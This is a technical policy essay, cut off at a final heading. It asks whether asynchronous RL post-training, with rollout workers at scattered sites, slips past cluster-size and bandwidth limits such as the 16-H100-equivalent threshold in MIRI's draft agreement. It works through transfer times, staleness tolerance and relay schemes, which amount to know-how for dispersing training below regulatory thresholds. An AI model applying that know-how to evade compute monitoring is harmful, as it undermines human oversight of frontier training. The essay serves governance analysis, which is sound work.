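# Reinforcement-learning post-training and loosely coupled compute as a weakness of cluster-size limits

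## What cluster-size limits restrict and how reinforcement learning is run

Cluster-size limits are rules on how much AI computing power anyone may link together without registering it, submitting to monitoring or getting permission. Most exist only as proposals, and their drafters often add a limit on how fast the links between chips may be. Both kinds of rule grew out of pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, which has needed thousands of specialised chips exchanging data at very high speed. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, much of the work consists of copies of the model writing out attempts at tasks, and the copies exchange little data while they write. If those copies can run far apart on ordinary connections, rules aimed at big, tightly linked clusters may miss them.

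### Chips and links

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Policy writers usually measure accelerators against Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and calls that much computing power one H100-equivalent. An H100 also has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which limits how much of a model it can hold.

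No single accelerator can train a large model in a reasonable time, so the links between accelerators (the interconnect) matter almost as much as the chips. The fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect accelerators within a server, which commonly holds eight, or within a rack, such as the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72. A group connected this way is called a scale-up domain and works almost as one machine. A slower network, often InfiniBand, connects the servers in a data centre and is still far faster than any household connection. Links beyond the building use private fibre or the public internet. Each link has a bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, usually measured in gigabits (Gbit/s, with eight gigabits to the gigabyte), and a latency, the delay before the data arrive.

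### Why pretraining called for one big cluster

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns text into predictions. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. It then works out, for every weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. That list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. An optimiser step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the step is

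w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the step size. The optimisers that developers really use add refinements, such as running averages of past gradients, but the dependence on g is the same. Making the prediction is the forward pass; working back through the model to get the gradient is the backward pass.

The size of these lists strains the network. Developers commonly store weights in BF16, a 16-bit (two-byte) format that covers the same range as a standard 32-bit number but with fewer significant digits. A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes in this format and fits on one H100 with a little room to spare. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would need about 1,340 gigabytes, more than sixteen H100s can hold. The gradient has one entry per weight, so it is the same size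 as the model when stored in the same format.

To get through trillions of tokens, developers run many replicas of the model at once and give each a different share of the text. This is data parallelism. Each of N replicas computes its own gradient, the replicas average them,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and all of them take the same step. If they skipped the averaging, they would drift apart into N separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. In the traditional scheme the exchange follows every batch of text, which may mean every few seconds.

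*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates the delay with round numbers. If a batch takes four seconds to compute and the exchange takes one, the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. If the replicas are at different sites and the exchange takes 60 seconds over the public internet, the chips compute for only 6.25% of the time. Chips are coupled even more tightly when a model is too large for one accelerator, because developers then split the model across several, which have to exchange intermediate results within every forward and backward pass.

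The illustration assumes an exchange after every batch, which is a weaker assumption than it used to be. Newer low-communication methods let replicas train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, and Kryś and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. They leave open whether low-communication methods can match the best conventional training. Pretraining is therefore less tied to a single building than it was, though it is still the kind of work that most clearly benefits from fast links.

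Large, tightly linked clusters were an attractive target for regulation because developers needed one to train a frontier model, few organisations could afford one, and they were hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 households. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors can also check a rule on clusters by counting chips and looking at cables, whereas to check a rule on the total computation in a training run, they need to know what the chips did.

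### Three forms of limit

Drafters have written the idea down in three forms, which a single text may combine and which fail in different ways.

The most familiar cluster-size limit is a cap on linked computing power. The nearest thing to a precedent is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required owners to report any set of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s and theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). That is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting, arguing that the government needed to know which companies had the hardware to develop powerful models (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed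 threshold, quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, kept the same computing power but raised the networking speed to over 300 Gbit/s and did not mention a single data centre.

Neither text forbade anyone to own or build anything. Both use link speed only to decide which machines count as one cluster. An interconnect cap, the second form, restricts the speed itself. Scher and colleagues include one in Article VII of their draft agreement, under which a technical body could restrict "the bandwidth and latency between different chips" to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. Inference means running a model without changing its weights, as a chatbot service does. They reason that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth than inference, so chips on slow cables can do inference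 but cannot train. They add that there are "various nuances", which matter because the cap is useful only to the extent that it separates the two activities.

The third form, a clause about joint work, counts chips together whenever they serve the same job, regardless of link speed or distance. It has the widest legal reach, but it depends on how people use the hardware, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the hardware.

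The running example is the "covered chip cluster" in that same draft agreement. The agreement was drafted by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². To make these limits enforceable, every covered chip cluster would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

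In the original wording, a covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with "aggregate effective computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips belong to one networked cluster if any of three conditions holds:

- they are "physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between their separate hosts (that is, server chassis) adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

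MIRI has since added a test based on memory. The drafters' examples of covered clusters include the NVL72 rack, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, every supercomputer, and three eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building. Two such servers have exactly sixteen accelerators, just too few to be covered.

The number 16 follows from the ceilings on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered owner of sixteen H100s, running them in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower ceiling of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper ceiling of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule does not affect hobbyists. The limit is still very low, about one six-thousandth of the Biden order's. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s on similar grounds, because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower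 than the links model developers rely on.

Suppose two buildings in different cities each house sixteen H100s and share a 10 Gbit/s line. The rule covers neither while they do separate work. Once they work on one job, the chips and the connection are unchanged, but the buildings become a covered cluster because they now meet the third condition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that, although the definition had forbidden scattered training from the start, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", because the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

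### One cycle of reinforcement learning

RL post-training starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts tasks instead of imitating text, and the training program adjusts its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers call the current version of the model the policy.

*Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source RL libraries by Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools, gives typical numbers. The trainer, the group of accelerators that updates the weights, selects 64 problems. Rollout workers, each running a copy of the policy, generate eight attempts at each problem, for a total of 512 rollouts. A checker then scores them. For mathematics, the checker can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it can be a set of tests.

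Next the trainer compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. Say two of the eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The group's average is 0.25, so each success lies 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The trainer uses these differences, called advantages, to compute a gradient, then takes an optimiser step that makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. The widely used method GRPO works this way, usually with some rescaling of the advantages. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Finally the trainer sends the new weights to the workers, which is called weight synchronisation, and the cycle starts again.

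Most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating text. A model produces text one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, and reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. Hugging Face estimates that generating 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.7 hours on one H100, or 28 minutes on eight.

Kryś and colleagues compare RL post-training with pretraining by the ratio of forward to backward passes. Pretraining has one forward pass for every backward pass, while in RL post-training the ratio can easily reach 1,000 to 1. This ratio reflects how much happens between one weight update and the next, and hence how rarely the machines have to synchronise. It does not mean that generation takes a thousand times the computing power, because a generating pass yields one token while a backward pass handles a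 whole rollout at once.

Rollout workers also never average gradients with one another. They send back text and scores, which are small, and they need less memory than a trainer because they compute no gradients. Kryś and colleagues mention that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1. (That must mean a compressed version, with less than one byte per weight.) They conclude that thousands of dispersed contributors on typical internet connections could share the generation. But they say little about sending the updated policy to every worker, which for a large model is by far the biggest transfer in the cycle. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes an RL system for scattered accelerators, identifies this full-weight broadcast as what slows existing systems when developers move them to such networks.

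### Taking turns or running at once

In synchronous operation, the trainer waits for the workers to finish a batch of rollouts, then updates the model while they wait. Every rollout then comes from the current policy, which keeps the method simple and correct, but expensive chips stand idle. The slowest rollout holds up the batch, and attempts at a single problem can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Rollouts that involve tools vary even more, since one may finish in seconds and another run for hours. Some developers put generation and training on the same accelerators and alternate between them. Synchronisation then adds almost no overhead, because the weights never leave the chips, but the two jobs can never overlap.

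Asynchronous operation runs rollout generation and training on separate pools of accelerators, with a buffer between them. Workers add finished rollouts to the buffer, the trainer takes a batch whenever it is ready, and the workers periodically receive new weights. By the time the trainer uses a rollout, the policy that generated it may be one or more updates out of date, so the trainer has to correct for the mismatch, tolerate it or discard the rollout. A deeper buffer allows more of this staleness. Some libraries in the Hugging Face survey prepare only one batch ahead, which limits staleness to a single update. Others let several batches queue, and a few set no limit on the queue. In PipelineRL, one of the surveyed libraries, workers load new weights between tokens, so successive versions of the policy generate parts of the same rollout.

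If a worker may lag a few updates behind, it can be farther from the trainer, because its new weights can arrive late without stopping the trainer. But developers adopted asynchronous operation to keep their chips busy, not to spread them out, and the pools may well stand in neighbouring racks. Ten of the sixteen libraries can send weights by a standard Nvidia broadcast routine, for which Hugging Face gives a delay of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds. Achieving that delay with sizeable models requires data-centre links.

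Running the same design over long distances takes more engineering. *ECHO-2* (2026), from several universities and the company Gradient, keeps one central trainer, places the rollout workers at remote sites and lets the user set how much staleness to allow, so that generating rollouts, sending data and training overlap. The experiments ran over real wide-area connections with models of 4 to 32 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, let alone the largest models.

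### The claim under test

Synthetic data generation is one of two other kinds of work that resemble rollout generation. A model writes text, such as worked solutions to problems, and developers later use that text to train the same model or another. The White House's July 2025 executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* lists synthetic data generation beside training and inference as a purpose for which companies build large data centres.

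Inference-time scaling improves a finished model's answers by using more computing power on each one, through longer reasoning or more attempts. It increases what the model can do without changing its weights, so a limit on training does not restrict it.

When Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement, they saw "early signs" in OpenAI's reasoning models that progress might come to depend less on large training runs. They warned that innovations making much better use of inference or fine-tuning could endanger the agreement. Their definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and another article would restrict research into distributed training methods. The agreement would therefore legally cover a distributed RL run.

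The claim under test is that work that tolerates slow links escapes hardware limits designed for work that needs fast ones. A cap on link speed can separate training from inference only if training is not itself largely inference. Under a size limit that groups chips by building or bandwidth, a hundred dispersed rollout workers count as a hundred small clusters, each perhaps too small for the limit to apply. How much this matters depends on how much of a serious training effort can be dispersed this way, and on how large and tightly linked a cluster the trainer still needs.

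## How much data each kind of work has to move, in theory

A job can run over slow links if it sends little data, sends it rarely, or can keep working while the data is in transit. The model's size and the training schedule are enough to estimate all three.

The times below assume a model with 32 billion weights and a link of 25 Gbit/s (3.125 gigabytes a second), the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. The agreement adds up the bandwidth of every link between separate hosts, so giving the whole 25 Gbit/s to a single transfer is generous. The times also ignore congestion and protocol overhead, so real transfers would take longer.

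Every estimate starts from the payload, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates as the number of values times the bytes per value. This gives 64 GB for the BF16 weights. The real file is slightly smaller, at 62 GB according to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model of this size with rollout workers around the world. Trainers often keep gradients in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, which takes four bytes per value and so gives 128 GB, the figure in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). *The Life of a Token* stresses that traffic depends on the payload and also on how many machines need the data and how they pass it round.

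| Work | What crosses the link | How often | Time at 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | Up to 256 GB from each replica | Every optimiser step | Up to 82 s |
| RL rollouts | 62 GB to each worker | Every policy update | 20 s |
| | About 164 MB of text back from all workers together | Every policy update | 0.05 s |
| Synthetic data | 62 GB to each worker, then text back | Weights once | 20 s |
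| Independent attempts at inference time | 62 GB to each worker, then prompts and answers | Weights once | 20 s |

### Averaging gradients

Data-parallel training moves the most data. Developers often use ring all-reduce, which arranges the replicas in a ring so that each sends data only to its neighbour. If each replica instead sent its whole gradient to all the others, every new replica would add to the traffic of all the others.

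Each of four replicas arranged in a ring cuts its 128 GB gradient into four 32 GB chunks. It sends one chunk to the next replica, which adds its own version of that chunk and passes the sum on. After three rounds, every replica holds the finished total for one chunk. Over three more rounds, the replicas pass the finished chunks around the ring until each has all four. By then each has sent six chunks, or 192 GB.

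With n replicas and a gradient of size G, each replica sends

2 · (n − 1)/n · G

as *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (2026) states. For two replicas that is 128 GB each, and as n grows the amount levels off at 256 GB. *ZeRO* (2019), which describes a way to save memory in large training runs, simply counts it as twice the gradient. At 25 Gbit/s, one exchange therefore takes 41 seconds between two replicas and approaches 82 seconds among many. If a batch takes four seconds to compute, as in the illustration by Kryś and colleagues, the chips in a large ring would work less than 5% of the time.

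Latency adds a second term, which *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) puts at 2(n − 1) times the delay of one link, since the data make that many hops. This is negligible inside a data centre. For a thousand scattered replicas with a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, it is 100 seconds, more than the transfer itself, although a tree-shaped exchange would cut it to about one second. The slowest link also limits the speed of the whole exchange, because a replica cannot start its next round until its neighbour's data arrive.

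Developers can cut the 82 seconds to 41 by sending gradients in BF16. If the replicas instead exchange data only once every 500 steps, as some low-communication methods allow, the 82 seconds averages out to 0.16 seconds per step. Pretraining therefore needs fast links only if developers want frequent, exact averaging.

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI considers an extreme case, a 72-trillion-parameter model pretrained at 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Light travels that distance in only 24 milliseconds. Each batch takes about five seconds to compute, and the sites can exchange gradients in 220 milliseconds if neighbouring sites are connected at 6 million Gbit/s. On a 25 Gbit/s link, the same exchange would take nearly 13 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost less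 than 1% as much as building the data centres. A rule that counts only chips in one building would treat this hypothetical run as 23 separate clusters, whereas a bandwidth test would detect it immediately.

### Sending out weights and getting text back

A rollout worker receives one set of weights per policy update. At 25 Gbit/s, sending the 62 GB of weights takes about 20 seconds, a quarter of the time for a large gradient exchange. This comparison slightly overstates reinforcement learning's advantage because it uses two-byte weights and four-byte gradients. With both in BF16, the gap shrinks to a factor of two.

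How often the data moves makes a bigger difference. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer took eight optimiser steps on each set of 4,096 rollouts. If the trainer consisted of many replicas on 25 Gbit/s links, exchanging gradients over those eight steps would take about 655 seconds, compared with 20 seconds to deliver the finished weights to a worker.

The return traffic is tiny. If 4,096 rollouts average 10,000 tokens each, the whole fleet's output for one update is 41 million tokens, or 164 MB at four bytes per token, and would cross the link in a twentieth of a second. *RollArt* (2025), which describes a system for training AI agents, also treats rollouts as small transfers that need a stable network more than a fast one, and weight updates as the main load. Some systems also send back the probability that the policy gave each token, which might double the 164 MB. Jaghouar and colleagues had the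 trainer recalculate those probabilities because the workers' values were not precise enough.

A single chip sends even less data. Hugging Face's estimate of 3.7 hours for 512 long rollouts implies that one H100 generates about 1,200 tokens a second, or roughly 40 kilobits a second of text. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside declared facilities, would send about 0.6 megabits a second. Any bandwidth cap low enough to block this traffic would also stop an ordinary chatbot service, which sends text at similar rates.

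Weight delivery is therefore the only part of rollout work that a bandwidth cap can slow. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the updates, describes delivery time as almost proportional to model size and inversely proportional to bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight is 1,000 GB, which takes 320 seconds to send at 25 Gbit/s. BF16 uses two bytes per weight and would double that time.

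Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses per token. Computing time depends mainly on the weights in use, but the trainer may have changed any of the model's weights, so it has to send updates for the whole model. These models therefore require more data to be sent per unit of computing than models that use all their weights for every token.

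### Work with a fixed model

A model's weights do not change while it generates synthetic data, so each worker has to download the 62 GB only once. Averaged over a month, that is 0.2 Mbit/s.

Discarding failed solutions further reduces the traffic relative to the computation. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) considers a developer who samples R solutions before finding a correct one and keeps only that one, so each solution kept takes R times as much computation. With the 32-billion-parameter model, R = 100 and solutions of 10,000 tokens, one H100 would run for nearly 14 minutes to produce 40 kilobytes to send.

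Independent attempts at inference time follow the same pattern. A coordinator sends one question to many workers, each writes its own answer, and a checker or a majority vote picks one. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each add up to 40 MB. For a vote, the workers could return only their final answers, which would total a few kilobytes. Because the attempts don't depend on one another, a slow link delays the first answer slightly but doesn't slow the work after that. Rollout generation is harder to distribute only because the policy keeps changing.

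### When a slow link holds up the run

In synchronous training, the transfer time is lost time. *When Shards Fly* (2026), a paper on faster weight updates, describes how the trainer and the rollout workers both stop until the last worker has installed the new weights. The share of time they spend working is

step time / (step time + transfer time)

where the step time is the time between policy updates when no transfer holds them up. Miahi and Belilovsky plot this kind of relationship for a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between transfers. Sending 14 GB of weights while keeping the chips 90% busy takes about 20 Gbit/s. If the 32-billion-parameter model has a step time of five minutes, the same target requires 15 Gbit/s.

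Asynchronous training changes the requirement, because the trainer can work on older rollouts while new weights are on their way. A link does not slow the run if

transfer time < step time × permitted staleness

where staleness is measured in policy updates. With a permitted staleness of one, the 32-billion-parameter model needs only 1.7 Gbit/s, and with three it needs 0.6 Gbit/s. The trillion-parameter model needs 27 Gbit/s at a staleness of one, just above MIRI's threshold, but 13 Gbit/s at two. A single extra update of staleness thus makes the difference between a cap that slows the run and one that does not. Measured compression, which can shrink weight updates a hundredfold, would lower all these requirements.

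Strictly, this is a minimum, because workers also need time to generate rollouts after the weights arrive. *ECHO-2* budgets for both. If the trainer publishes weights every p updates, uses R rollouts per update and draws on workers that together produce μ rollouts a second, it stays busy when

p × step time ≥ transfer time + p × R/μ

A slow link leaves less time for generation, so the developer needs more workers. For the 32-billion-parameter model with five-minute steps and new weights at every update, the 20-second delivery leaves 280 seconds for generation, and the developer needs 7% more rollout capacity than with an instant link. The developer cannot publish the trillion-parameter model's weights at every update, because delivery takes 320 seconds, which is longer than the whole step. Publishing every second update requires 2.1 times the capacity needed with an instant link, and publishing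 every fourth update requires 1.4 times. In the *ECHO-2* experiments, the trainer's idle time fell close to zero at about the fleet size that this formula predicted.

The formula is conservative because it assumes workers produce no useful output with the old policy while new weights are arriving. A slow link requires either more workers or older rollouts, and up to a point the developer can choose which. The permitted staleness is an assumption in the calculation, and experiments are needed to find how old a rollout can be before learning suffers.

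### One uplink and many workers

So far each worker has had the full 25 Gbit/s to itself. If the trainer sends a separate copy to every worker over one outgoing connection, the copies compete. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*, give the time for one update as

NS/B

where N is the number of workers, S the size of the update and B the bandwidth of the trainer's uplink. For a hundred workers, 62 GB and 25 Gbit/s, that is 33 minutes. The trillion-parameter model would take almost nine hours.

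Extra workers therefore stop helping at some point. They share out the generation, whose time falls roughly as 1/N, but they lengthen the broadcast in proportion to N. If one worker alone would need g seconds to generate the whole batch, a synchronous run is fastest at

N = √(gB/S)

In the 32-billion-parameter example, one H100 would need about nine hours to generate the 41 million tokens, so the optimal number of single-H100 workers is about 41. With that many workers, generation and broadcast each take about 13 minutes. Quadrupling the bandwidth would only double the optimal number of workers.

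Li and colleagues tested their version of this model on a much smaller scale. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights used instead of changing the full model, and sent its 139.5 MB over a shared 1 Gbit/s uplink. The run was fastest with about four workers, at 21.4 seconds per update, and slowed to 24.6 seconds with eight. The predicted times were within a second of every measurement. But they throttled links inside one cluster, so the test did not include the erratic delays of a real long-distance network.

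Relays remove most of this penalty. In *ECHO-2*, the trainer sends the weights to a few workers, and each forwards every piece to the next worker as soon as it arrives. The trainer's uplink therefore doesn't have to carry a copy for every worker, and each worker's own connection becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the trainer can send 800 Mbit/s and each worker can receive 100 Mbit/s. If the trainer supplies a hundred workers directly, each gets 8 Mbit/s and the 62 GB take 17 hours. With eight forwarding chains, the transfer takes about 83 minutes plus a short delay along each chain, and adding workers barely increases that time.

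Forwarding saves little time when few workers share the uplink. With nine workers, it cut the *ECHO-2* broadcast from 1,830 seconds to 1,437. Jaghouar and colleagues used dedicated relay servers for the same purpose, and their broadcasts averaged 14 minutes. Relays cannot speed up a worker's own connection, so the slow-link condition still applies, with the worker's download speed in place of the trainer's uplink.

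### How the computing divides

The weakness in cluster limits also depends on how much of the computing is rollout generation. If N now stands for the number of weights the model uses per token, generating a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training on the same token takes another forward pass (2N) and a backward pass (4N), or 6N in total. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the two to get 8N for a token that the policy generates once and the trainer uses once.

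On that count, generation is only a quarter of the work, and its share can be lower. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2N for a reference model, a frozen copy that some methods use to stop the policy from drifting too far. This reduces generation's share to a fifth. Training on each rollout twice also lowers the share, because it adds work per generated token.

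Generation gains ground when the trainer never uses much of what the workers write. If they generate r tokens for every token the trainer uses, generation's share of the operations is

2r / (2r + 6) = r / (r + 3)

which reaches one half at r = 3 and 80% at r = 12. Developers do discard rollouts on this scale. Jaghouar and colleagues dropped groups of attempts that all earned the same reward and kept sampling until they had a full batch of informative ones. They report about four times as much computing for inference as for training, which by this formula would mean twelve generated tokens for each one used. *Divergent Paths* (2026) drops such groups too and attributes 89% of its operations to generation. Its count includes text that the model only read, such as prompts, so part of that share does not come from discarding.

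Jaghouar and colleagues expect the balance to shift further as models attempt harder problems and succeed less often. Their reasoning is sound, but they work at Prime Intellect, which builds software for decentralised training and has an interest in that outcome. A developer who got better at choosing problems of the right difficulty would discard less and shift the balance the other way.

Generation takes a larger share of chip-hours than of operations, because the policy writes one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole rollout at once. On each generation pass, the chip reads the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them unless it can work on many rollouts together. In their analysis of RL systems, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) identify sequential generation as the policy's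 bottleneck in elapsed time.

At Hugging Face's estimate of 1,200 tokens a second, an H100 running the 32-billion-parameter model performs about 8% of the operations it is capable of. Epoch AI assumes 30% for training. At those rates, generation takes about 55% of the chip-hours even if the trainer uses every token, and about 94% if it uses one in twelve. Better generation software would lower both shares. A size limit applies to the number of chips, so the share of chip-hours is the better guide to how much hardware a developer could place outside the main cluster. For a ceiling on training operations, such as the 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft, the operation count matters instead.

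The 6N figure also shows how the size of the trainer affects the link speed it needs. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on all 41 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Sixteen H100s at 30% of their peak speed would need 28 minutes, so a 20-second weight delivery hardly matters. With 1,024 H100s, the step takes 26 seconds, and the delivery only just fits at a staleness of one. The larger trainer would soon need faster links, bigger batches or more tolerance for old rollouts. Size limits and bandwidth caps therefore do not reinforce each other here, because a developer whose trainer has to stay small takes longer steps and can manage with slower links.

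### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas treat a replica as a single machine at the end of a link. That is roughly right for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights fit on one H100. The trillion-parameter model needs at least thirteen H100s to hold its weights at one byte per weight, and those chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token they generate. The 1,000 GB delivery doesn't include that traffic. Its volume depends on how the developer splits the model, and most of it needs the fast links inside a server or rack. A single rollout worker of that size would come close to MIRI's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, even without a second worker or a trainer.

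## What controlled experiments show about old rollouts and smaller weight updates

How slow a link can be depends on how stale rollouts can get before learning suffers and how small a weight update can be. Researchers have to measure both by experiment, and they have done so mostly in ordinary data centres, where they can vary the delay and keep everything else the same.

### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

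An RL gradient estimates how to improve the policy that generated the rollouts. If the trainer has updated the policy since then, the rollouts contain outputs in different proportions than the current policy would produce. Researchers call such rollouts off-policy.

Suppose a model can answer a maths problem by algebra, which is always right and scores 1, or by guessing, which is always wrong and scores 0. The old policy chose each approach half the time, and the current policy chooses algebra 80% of the time. The old rollouts average 0.5, so algebra seems to beat the average by 0.5. The current policy averages 0.8, so algebra's real advantage is only 0.2. Training on the old rollouts without correction would push the model towards algebra too strongly.

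The usual correction is the importance ratio, which is the probability that the current policy gives a piece of text divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for algebra and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for guessing. Weighting each rollout by its ratio gives an average score of

0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8

which is correct for the current policy.

The correction becomes less reliable as the two policies become more different. If the old policy chose an approach 1% of the time and the current one chooses it 30% of the time, each rollout using that approach gets a weight of 30, and a few rollouts can dominate the gradient. The problem is worse for long rollouts, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Many methods therefore use a separate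 ratio for each token and limit how large it can get, which is called clipping.

Meta's RL system caps the ratio, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LlamaRL* that a cap between 2 and 10 generally worked well. With a cap of 10, a ratio of 30 counts as 10. A lower cap makes the gradient less noisy but leaves more of the error uncorrected. When the team trained models with 8 and 70 billion weights, training sometimes became unstable without the correction but stayed stable with it.

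GRPO clips the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, for example at 0.8 and 1.2. Once the current policy is 20% likelier than the old one to write a token from a successful rollout, that token stops contributing to the gradient. This helps limit how far a batch of old rollouts can push the policy, but doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable* that clipping depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote, so the probabilities of other possible tokens can shift without triggering it.

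The ratio also reflects differences unrelated to the rollouts' age. Rollout workers and trainers run different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same text even when the weights are identical. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced this mismatch by computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision on both the rollout workers and the trainers. The pass rate their model was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Using workers in different places with different chips would probably increase the mismatch, but experiments on a uniform cluster cannot measure by how much.

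### Experiments with a few updates of staleness

Several companies have compared asynchronous and synchronous RL. *Part II* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ROLL Flash, a system from Alibaba. *DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Meituan uses to train its own models.

| System | Weights in the model | Permitted staleness | Speed relative to synchronous training | Quality relative to synchronous training |
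|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLL Flash | 8 billion | 2 and 8 updates | Up to 2.24 times on reasoning, 2.72 times on agent tasks | About equal on maths tests |
| DORA | 32 billion | 3 updates | Up to 2.12 times | Training reward about equal over 100 steps |
| DORA in production | About 500 billion | – | Rollouts 3.6 to 6.2 times as fast | No comparison |
| LlamaRL | 8 billion | 1 or more updates | 2.5 times | About equal on maths tests |
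| LlamaRL | 70 billion | 1 or more updates | 4.0 times | No comparison |
| LlamaRL | 405 billion | 1 or more updates | 10.7 times | No comparison |

Most of the speed comes from no longer waiting for the longest rollout. In an upper bound that Lu and colleagues derive for the time per update, the longest rollout adds

longest generation time / (α + 1)

where α is the permitted staleness. The first one or two updates of staleness therefore bring most of the benefit. With 24 accelerators for training and 16 for generation, a staleness of one made training 28% faster and a staleness of two made it 64% faster, while higher values added nothing. A staleness of two was enough in most of their configurations.

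This matters for slow links because long rollouts and slow weight deliveries both add to staleness. If a staleness of eight updates does no harm and the longest rollouts account for two, delivering the weights can take up to six. With five-minute steps, that is 30 minutes, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight would need a link of about 4.4 Gbit/s, compared with 27 Gbit/s at a staleness of one.

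Only part of LlamaRL's 10.7-fold speedup came from asynchrony. On 1,024 H100s, a step with the largest model took 636 seconds in the synchronous system and 60 seconds in the fastest asynchronous one. But the fastest version also ran the rollout workers in 8-bit precision, and without that a step took about 100 seconds. Separating rollout generation from training also let Wu and colleagues split each copy of the model across fewer chips, which saves time whether or not the rollouts are old.

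The evidence on quality is weakest for the largest models. LlamaRL's accuracy comparison covers only the smallest of its three models. Hu and colleagues judged it too expensive to run every alternative on the 4,096 accelerators of their production cluster. Their production model improved from 47.6 to 99.3 on a test in which an agent handles telecoms customer service. This shows that asynchronous RL can train a model of about 500 billion weights well, but not whether fresher rollouts would have trained it better.

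How rollouts become stale may matter as well as how many updates behind they are. In DORA, the version of the policy that starts a rollout also finishes it. Hu and colleagues compared this with a method in which successive versions write parts of the same rollout, and that method ended with a lower reward at the same staleness limit of three. A simpler scheme that was always one update behind also did worse than DORA. But DORA has to run several versions of the model at once and move unfinished rollouts between machines. Each move can transfer tens of gigabytes of stored intermediate results, which is easy inside a data centre but slow elsewhere.

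### Where the limit of eight comes from

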